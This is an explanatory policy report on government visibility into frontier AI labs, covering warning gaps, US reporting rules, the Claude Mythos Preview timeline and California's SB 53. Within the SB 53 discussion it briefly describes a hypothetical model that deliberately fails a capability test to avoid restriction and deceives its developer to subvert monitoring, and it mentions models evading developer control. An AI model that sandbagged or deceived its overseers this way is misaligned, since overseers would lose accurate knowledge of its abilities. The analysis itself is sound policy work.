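# What governments can see inside frontier AI labs: reporting duties, pre-release testing and intelligence

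## What does a government need to know about a frontier lab, and by when?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Before a lab releases a new model, its staff know or could find out things about it that no official knows. Governments have several ways of learning these things sooner. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to file certain reports. Two government testing centres, CAISI in the US Department of Commerce and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, examine some models before release under voluntary agreements. Employees and outside assessors see some of what happens inside the labs, and intelligence agencies can collect information that companies do not volunteer. How useful these sources are depends on what a government needs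 to learn and how soon.

### The life of a model

A model starts as a training run, in which the lab uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. During the run, the lab saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. It then trains the model further on narrower material. A skill may appear at any point in this process without anyone having looked for it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts to propose an early-warning system, warns that new capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed for some time.

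Internal use comes next, though it often overlaps with training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "exclusively" and counts any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is better here, because a model on public sale may still be doing research inside the lab that nobody outside can see. Such work can begin early. In the second paper's examples, Anthropic said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system,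 to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

After that, the lab may give selected partners access, then release the model publicly, then keep improving it. The lab can add new tools to a released model or train it further, and Charnock and colleagues point out that extra computing time during use can raise the model's effective ability far beyond what its training budget implies.

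| Stage | What exists | Who can normally observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | A plan, a computing cluster, an unfinished model | The lab; chip and cloud suppliers know about the hardware only |
| Intermediate versions | Checkpoints with partly formed skills | The lab's training and evaluation staff |
| Internal use | A working model, applied to the lab's own code and research | Staff with access; outside assessors if the lab invites them |
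| Access for selected partners | A near-final model | The partners, and government testers where the lab grants pre-release access |
| Public release | A model with its public safeguards | Anyone, including rivals and attackers |
| Later upgrades | The same model with new tools, more computing time or more training | Users see the effects; the lab knows what it changed |

Stix and colleagues expected the internal stage to grow. A lab that can automate its researchers' work has a strong reason to keep its best system for itself, and releasing less gives competitors less to learn from. They thought labs would likely use some of the most advanced systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them. They based this forecast on incentives and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about existing internal use. If the forecast is even partly right, a reporting duty that begins at public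 release would never apply to some of the models a government would most want to know about.

### Four dates

A capability jump is a gain in what a lab's best model can do that is large or fast compared with the earlier trend. Any such gain has four dates that matter to a government:

- T₁: the capability exists, meaning that some version of the model could do the thing if someone asked it in the right way.
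- T₂: the lab recognises it.
- T₃: an official who could act on it learns of it.
- T₄: the capability has effects outside the lab, whether through release, theft of the weights, an accident, or a rival building the same thing.

The warning gap is the time from T₁ to T₃. Warning is useful only if

T₄ − T₃ > R,

where R is the time the government needs to respond. R depends on the response. Officials can telephone a lab within the hour, while finding and patching flaws in the software of power stations and waterworks takes months.

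Suppose a lab starts training a model on 1 December. On 2 March a checkpoint becomes able to find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs water plants. The lab's evaluators happen to run the right test on 23 March. Lawyers and managers discuss the result, and on 10 April the lab tells an official. The warning gap, from the capability appearing to the official learning of it, is 39 days. The lab releases the model in early June, and on 15 June criminals who have got round its safeguards attack a utility. The official has had 66 days to prepare, but protecting the utilities takes 90, so the warning came 24 days too late.

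Faster reporting alone would not have been enough. If the lab had called on the day of the test, the government would have had 84 days, six fewer than it needed. The official needed to know before 17 March, so the lab and the reporting channel together had barely two weeks after the capability emerged to find and report it. The other remedy is to delay T₄. If the lab had held the release back until the middle of July, a call on 10 April would have been soon enough, provided nobody stole the weights in the meantime.

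These dates can fall in a different order. Officials may first hear of a capability from its victims, in which case T₃ comes after T₄. A lab can also release a model without knowing what the model can do.

The delay between T₁ and T₂ is a matter of testing, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a formal model of it. They place danger on a single scale, y, and give the evaluators a "test sensitivity" r(y), the rate at which their tests pick up danger at each level. The estimate that comes out is the highest level any test has detected. Tests for skills the model lacks simply fail, so the estimate is a lower bound and never a false alarm. If the model's true level is y and the threshold of concern is y\*, the chance of noticing that it has crossed is

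P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

The chance of detection is zero at the moment the model crosses the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, an invented figure, the chance is 39 per cent once the model is one unit past the threshold, 63 per cent at two units and 86 per cent at four. A large jump is therefore easier to catch than a small one, but only if the lab has tests hard enough to measure it. If the sensitivity, r, is zero above the threshold, the lab detects nothing, however many easier tests it runs. This is a current concern because Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of research engineering and programming, may be close to saturation for the strongest models. The single scale is a simplification, and Bova and colleagues say that measuring the real sensitivity of a set of tests is usually hard.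 Still, some delay in detection is normal in practice, even when a lab tests honestly.

Between T₂ and T₃ the obstacles are institutional. Interviews for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that companies feared officials would leak their trade secrets, and that they could face legal exposure if, for example, a test showed that a model could infer classified nuclear information. In 2024 companies also had no obvious office to report to. The paper proposes separate roles for the "finders" of a capability, a "coordinator" who sorts reports, and the "defenders" who can act on them. T₃ comes only when a report reaches a defender, not when it reaches an intake office. The right agency already exists for cyber or biological threats, but it was less clear who was responsible for a model's capacity to operate autonomously or deceive its overseers.

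The same proposal includes a hypothetical case much like the one above, but with a better outcome. A lab finds a leap in cyber ability partway through a training run and reports it, and federal agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An adversary later builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little, mostly because the scenario gives the agencies a full year's head start.

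### Harm, danger and pace

Besides dangerous capabilities, a government may want to know whether an AI system has already done harm or whether AI progress has sped up.

Harm is the most familiar of these, since aviation and medicine have long had systems for reporting it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended "adverse event reporting" to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and treated testing before deployment as a separate subject. Reports of harm are hard to dismiss because they describe events that have already happened. But they arrive at or after T₄, unless the harm is small and foreshadows a larger one.

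Evaluators learn whether a particular model is dangerous by testing it, and they can do so before anyone is hurt. But if they find that a model can help design a pathogen, they still know little about how quickly the lab will produce its next model.

Pace is the hardest to observe. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, asked how an outsider could tell that AI systems were taking over AI research and speeding it up. Benchmarks, they argued, are a poor guide. They mostly cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue, and a high score does not show how much faster a real team now works. They proposed 14 measures to be read together. For confidential reporting to governments they favoured four:

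- how far AI is used in high-stakes decisions;
- incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process;
- how the company divides its computing power among uses;
- the share of research spending that goes to capital.

Charnock and colleagues would add how long models work without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that staff using Mythos Preview had a mean fourfold productivity gain. That figure is evidence about the pace of progress, but it does not show that progress is four times faster, because shortages of computing power may hold research back however productive the researchers become.

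*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario that shows how a channel built for one kind of information can miss another. One generation of models speeds up a lab's research two or three times, and preliminary estimates put the next at ten times. The lab uses the new model for its own research because it fears a less careful competitor. In the early months there is no victim and no incident, so a system for reporting harm would have nothing to report. Testers who examine only models headed for release might never receive this one. Some employees are worried but do not know whom to tell, and the national security officials who have heard of such runaway acceleration rank it below other threats. The scenario is hypothetical, and its premise that research feeds back on itself this strongly is disputed, but the same channels could miss a twofold acceleration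 just as easily.

The pace of progress also affects the inequality above. If progress doubles in speed, the time before a rival matches a capability may shrink by about half, while R stays the same. Chan and colleagues make the general point that human and institutional responses may not speed up with the technology, although they allow that faster progress could also bring better defensive tools. A government that learned of the acceleration early could at least start shortening R before it had a specific model to worry about.

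### The first federal duty to report training

The United States briefly required frontier labs to report much of this. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe current and planned training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing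 clusters had to report their location and total computing power if the clusters could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations if it could run at its theoretical maximum.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about the industries that national defence depends on. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, described the plan as a survey requiring companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Her department sent the survey on 26 January 2024. A year after the order, the department said that companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

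Commerce then tried to make the duty routine. The rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have required companies to give notice every quarter of any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds. It said the computing threshold then exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

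Under the rule, the imaginary lab's government would have learned of the training run early but might have learned of the test result late. The lab would have had to include a run planned for 1 December in the notice due on 15 October, so officials would have known about it four and a half months before the capability existed. The test result came on 23 March, and the next notice was due on 15 April. If Commerce sent its questions that same day, the lab could answer as late as 15 May, which is 31 days before the attack and five weeks after the lab's own telephone call. The rule also covered tests of any "developed" model, which a company might have read as excluding a checkpoint.

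The proposal would have offered hints about pace. Planned training runs and total computing power show the scale of a lab's effort, but the listed topics did not include how the lab divided that power or how much of its research AI was doing. Commerce could have asked, since the proposal let it raise other national security matters. A threshold measured in operations also becomes less useful as training methods and hardware improve. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations one year may need fewer the next, and a better algorithm may produce a jump in capability without any training run reaching the threshold.

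*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* had already pointed out that an indefinite reporting regime was open to legal challenge, because the government had historically used this part of the Defense Production Act for limited surveys of defence industries. It also found that the bureau receiving the reports was poorly placed to share them across the government on the scale an early-warning system would need.

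President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), four months after Commerce had proposed its rule, so no court had to settle the question. The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act, which Commerce had cited as a source of its authority along with an older delegation of power. A later president could in principle order another survey if the act remained in force and the courts accepted that use of it. The government lost its standing order to collect advance notice of large training runs, and labs no longer had to hand over results they might prefer to withhold. Executive Order 14409, which took up some of the same tasks in 2026, relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

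## How long do new capabilities exist inside a lab before outsiders learn of them?

Labs seldom publish the date on which their staff began using a model, so outsiders can measure the delay in only a few cases. The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of it for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from the general public, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

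### Claude Mythos Preview, from internal use to public release

The starting date is 24 February, when Anthropic began using the first early version of the model internally, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the announcement. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems, which it had not done for any earlier model.

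The public learned of a new Anthropic model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. According to the draft, training was complete and the model was far ahead of all others in cyber ability. Anthropic then confirmed that some customers were already testing it. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

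On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model (Anthropic, 2026). The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview more widely, but it described an "eventual goal" of letting its users safely deploy models of the same class at scale (quoted in Willison).

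Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to vetted institutions. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July.

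| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin wide internal use | 0 |
| 26 March | The press reports the leaked draft | 30 |
| 29 March | The press reports private warnings to officials | 33 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners | 42 |
| 13 April | Britain's AISI publishes its test results | 48 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
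| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return after the US order | 127 |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that an EU agency has Mythos 5 | 198 |

For the US government, then, the warning gap was at most 33 days if it started on 24 February. It may have started earlier, because the model existed before staff began using it and some of its skills may have appeared during training. But its hacking ability grew after the early versions, so for some skills the gap may have started later. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, whose cyber skills were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Some of the capabilities that alarmed officials may therefore not have existed in February.

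The date of the first briefing is also uncertain. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had briefed senior US officials "prior to any external release". If that includes release to the customers who were testing the model by 26 March, officials knew within 30 days. If it means only Project Glasswing, some customers may have known before the government did.

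### Who was told, and who could use the model

Senior US officials knew enough to act before the announcement. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies about AI security and how to respond if models came to give attackers an advantage, according to heise online's summary of a CNBC report. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos. A company official told the Miami Herald that the earlier briefings had included staff from CAISI and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from attack.

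A briefing did not guarantee access. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, although some other government agencies could, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An agency that has only a company's description of a model can alert the industries it protects, but it cannot run the model on their software to find flaws.

Britain did better at first. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published results six days after the 7 April announcement, so it either had the model before the announcement or tested it very quickly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, gives no starting date for the institute's access. Anthropic's system card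 mentions unnamed government organisations among the outside testers, which fits the earlier date but does not prove it. Anthropic could end the arrangement when it chose, and in September it released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

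The European Union waited longest. On 17 April a Commission spokesman told reporters that Anthropic had been in talks with the EU about its models, including unreleased ones (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web reported four or five meetings, starting shortly after the announcement, before progress stalled and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic told the Commission only at the end of May that it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The public got Fable 5 little more than a week later. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, which was by then three months old.

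US and European officials faced very different delays with the same model. US officials had at least 72 days between learning of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. European officials knew of Mythos from the announcement, if not from the leak, but for most of the next nine weeks they had no promise that any EU body would be able to examine it.

### Earlier cases, and results from unreleased models

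In 2025, Stix and colleagues collected the few older cases on record. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The company finished Voice Engine, a system for generating speech, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, at least six months before ChatGPT came out.

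The 15 weeks from the first internal use of Mythos to Fable 5 were shorter than six months, but may have covered just as much progress because capabilities were improving faster. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and its best models' scores rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the run-up to Mythos as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. Even at the lower figure, 15 weeks would hold as much progress as about 28 weeks at the old rate. The Mythos score has wide error bars because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster improvement would last.

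These cases also leave out any model a lab never disclosed. A model that is never released has no release date to count back from.

Outsiders sometimes learn of an unreleased system from a publication about its work. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a system for writing code, only inside the company, for work on Instagram and Facebook. Stix and colleagues knew of it from an academic paper.

Outsiders can infer from a publication of this kind that the system had the ability by the time the results were written up. The publication may not show when the system first had the ability, how many other problems it failed on, or how much computing time and human guidance it needed. Success at one task also does not show whether a model is equally strong at hacking or biology. The lab decides whether to publish, and it has much more reason to publicise an impressive result than a faster way of training models.

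### Why a lab keeps a model, and why it lets go

Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos Preview, citing safety, and noted that its own safety policy had not required it to. Another lab with the same model could have released it in April. Cost may also have mattered, since the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Limited computing power would be a reason for a slow launch even if the model were harmless.

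In the system card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but withheld the details because they were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to take the most important part of the explanation on trust.

A lab's strongest motive for keeping a model to itself may be the model's value in AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, focuses on this motive, noting that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access would look small beside the progress it could make. The paper adds that being first may be so profitable that a lab would rather wait until it has an unbeatable system than sell rivals an early version. It gives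 the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build safe superintelligence as its only product, which implies that it will keep its earlier models internal.

They also worry about how labs treat models that only staff can use. Such a model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and wider access to the company's code and computers, and the lab may not discover what the model can do until something goes wrong. Anthropic's account of Mythos gives this concern some support. It reported that early internal versions had taken a few problematic actions, and that internal use had exposed problems in the company's safety processes.

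The evidence from Mythos for the larger forecast is mixed. Anthropic used the model internally first and has not released Mythos Preview to the public, but it began selling a model of the same class within 15 weeks. The forecast depends on a model being worth more for doing research than as a product, and by Anthropic's own estimate Mythos had not reached that point. The company calculated that its staff's fourfold productivity gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Outsiders cannot check the calculation, and Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. If a later model does become more valuable for research than as a product, the lab will have less incentive to release it just when information about it is most valuable to a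 government.

For now, competition gives labs a reason to release models sooner. GPT-5.5 came close enough to Mythos on several cyber tests that some observers saw little difference between them, and OpenAI started a rival programme for finding software flaws. Once a competitor sells something similar, holding a model back protects fewer people and loses the lab more customers. Anthropic also had investors to consider. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the US order of 12 June, at a valuation above $900 billion. The article also reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the US government had approved. Officials who know about a model can therefore lengthen the interval between internal use and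 public release, and gain time to prepare.

### Did public trends already give the warning?

There is a reasonable case that published results told governments roughly what was coming, and if so, they might not need to see inside the labs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that public models had shown sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. In the same month, OpenAI classed a model as "high capability" in cybersecurity for the first time. Anyone following the field should have expected that a model would soon be dangerously good at hacking.

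The date when a model as good as Mythos would arrive was harder to predict. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, turning a known flaw into a working attack. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos was due in early November. An official who needed 90 days to protect the country's utilities, and relied on the trend to finish just in time, would have started in August, two months after Fable 5 came out. The seven-month error was about five times the 42 days between internal use and the announcement.

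The trend may have held up better for finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much the model improved discovery in practice. The model did produce fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were severe, which saves human time.

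In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Mythos was in line with the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, though he considered that ability itself a break. A government can use a forecast based on model size only if it knows that a lab is training a much larger model, and before the leak only Anthropic and those it chose to tell knew this. Governments could have learned it from reports of training runs, like those the United States required until January 2025, if the run was large enough to require reporting.

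Outsiders also needed time to measure the jump once they knew about it. Many of the cyber benchmarks available in April were too easy to separate Mythos from GPT-5.5, and the gap became clear only after researchers released harder ones. Epoch AI published its seven-month estimate on 11 June, two days after Fable 5 went on sale.

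## What must developers report to California, and what triggers a report?

In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), taking up part of the work that the federal government had dropped. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires frontier labs to publish some information about their models and send more to the state in confidence. It does not require any official to approve a model. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers' models. SB 53 was the compromise, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) recounts.

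One of the legislature's stated reasons for the act was that prompt incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But most of the act's duties begin when a lab releases a model or when somebody gets hurt, and hardly any begin when a capability emerges.

### Who must report

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, but the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also sets out how to count the operations. The total includes those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) or other material changes. A developer is a "large frontier developer",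 with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Being a large frontier developer | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Making a model available to third parties | The public | By the time of deployment |
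| Incident report | All frontier developers | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery |
| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A regular schedule | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable interval that the developer chooses |

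Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters.

A lab becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, but it does not have to tell the state that the run has begun. The federal rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required labs to report such runs months in advance. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a checkpoint from early in a run may not count as one.

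The revenue test leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is superintelligence, could train a model far past the compute threshold while selling nothing. Unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue, California would not require it to produce a safety framework or a summary of the risks of internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalty section covers only large developers.

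### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of what a lab must assess or report depends on the act's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

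- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The cyber provision is narrow. If a criminal gang steered a model like Mythos Preview through an attack on a water plant, the attack might fall outside the definition because the model had human supervision, though malicious. The weapons provision has no such limit, since it also covers a model that helps a person. The definition does not include faster AI research, so a lab could double its pace of research without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, unless the faster work made one of the listed dangers more likely.

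### What labs must publish, and when

A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it sets and tests capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must then follow the framework, though it chooses the thresholds itself. Officials can learn from the framework what the lab intends to test for, but the framework doesn't include the results.

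A developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. In the report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use therefore never triggers a transparency report, and a customer trial may not either if the customers are mainly testing the model.

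Mythos Preview is an example of how late this report can come, assuming the model was over the compute threshold. Anthropic published the system card on the day it gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners, 42 days after internal use began. If the earlier trial by customers counted as evaluation, the company published it exactly on the deadline.

Labs may also redact trade secrets and any information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years, but the act doesn't give officials a routine right to read it.

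### Why a capability jump is not an incident

A critical safety incident is any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

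The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model, the lab would not have to file an incident report with California unless someone died or was injured as a result. If a lab found that a checkpoint could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the discovery would not count as an incident. Nor would a model finding flaws in every major operating system, provided the lab's own staff were running it and nobody was harmed.

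Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. Late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). There is a fair argument for requiring harm, since emergency officials can tell whether someone has died more easily than they can judge a benchmark score, and a lab that had to report every worrying test result might run fewer tests. But the requirement also means developers report these incidents only after harm has occurred.

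Deception is an exception, because a lab may have to report it even if nobody is hurt. Suppose a model deliberately fails a biology test so that its developer will not restrict it. The act excludes tests of deception, but this test was designed to measure knowledge of biology, so the exclusion might not apply and the lab could have to file a report. If the same model passed the test openly, the lab would not have to report anything, although the model would be just as capable. The lab also has to notice the deception and decide for itself, at least at first, whether the behaviour shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

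The deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In the earlier example, an imaginary lab's checkpoint gained the ability to break into the software of water plants on 2 March. The test result of 23 March triggers no incident report. Criminals then attack a utility on 15 June. If the lab learns of the attack that day and the attack qualifies, the report is due on 30 June, 120 days after the capability appeared. If people are still in danger, the lab must alert an authority within 24 hours, but the utility probably knows about the attack by then. And because criminals directed the attack, the lab's lawyers could argue that it was not a critical safety incident.

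### The confidential summary of internal risk

One duty covers models that nobody outside the lab can use. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The bill's earlier text would have made these assessments public, but according to the committee analysis, the amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries.

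The developer writes the summary, and the act does not list what it must contain. A lab need not give the date when staff began using a model, its test scores, how long it works without human direction or how much it speeds up research. The duty covers only assessments that exist. A lab must make some, because it has to publish and follow a framework for assessing internal risk, but it decides in that framework how often and how thoroughly to assess. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but a short, vague summary might still be legal.

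Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement, less than half the three months between summaries. If summaries are due every 91 days and a lab starts using a new model on a random day, there is a 46 per cent chance that a due date falls within the next 42 days. A lab that files by calendar quarter would have filed on 31 March, a week before Mythos Preview was announced. A lab that had filed at the end of February would next have filed at the end of May, about a week before Fable 5 went on sale. Either summary could include only the assessments that the lab had finished by then.

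The developer may also propose "another reasonable schedule" in writing. This could mean more frequent reports, or a report whenever a new model enters internal use, which would be far more useful to the state, but it could also mean longer gaps between reports. The act does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. It mentions written updates "as appropriate", but sets no deadline for them after an alarming result.

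Labs file the summaries through a portal that also takes incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places the portal under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Reports on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and only personnel with a specific need to know may read them. These protections give labs some reason to be candid, but they also make it harder for the information to reach the people who patch software or monitor biological threats, many of whom work for the federal government.

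It is unclear whether Cal OES may share an internal-use summary with the federal government. The act expressly allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send it incident reports and reports from employees, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. Legislators may have left them out deliberately, since they are the most sensitive documents the act creates. The act could also be read to allow sharing, since nothing in it prohibits this and a federal expert can have a "specific need to know" as easily as a state one. A cautious official might delay sharing an alarming summary for days while resolving this question. The lab could avoid the delay by sending the federal government a copy itself, but SB 53 does not require it to.

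Even a prompt and detailed summary would leave Cal OES with few options. The act gives Cal OES no power to test the model, demand the underlying assessment or delay a release. The office could advise the governor or warn utilities in general terms, if confidentiality rules allowed.

### Does the threshold still catch the most capable models?

These reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

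SB 53 counts the training that follows the first long run as well as the run itself, and Kaplan's figure for Anthropic also includes that later training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed on X that the company had counted reinforcement learning and other later training.

They could still differ when a lab builds one model from another. If Anthropic makes a new Claude by training an older one further, the older model's training counts too under the act. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI both build some models this way. A chain of models could then exceed 10²⁶ operations in total even if no single stage did. The clarification about reinforcement learning does not show whether Anthropic counted the whole chain. The act does not mention the computing that a large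 model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, so a lab could probably leave that out.

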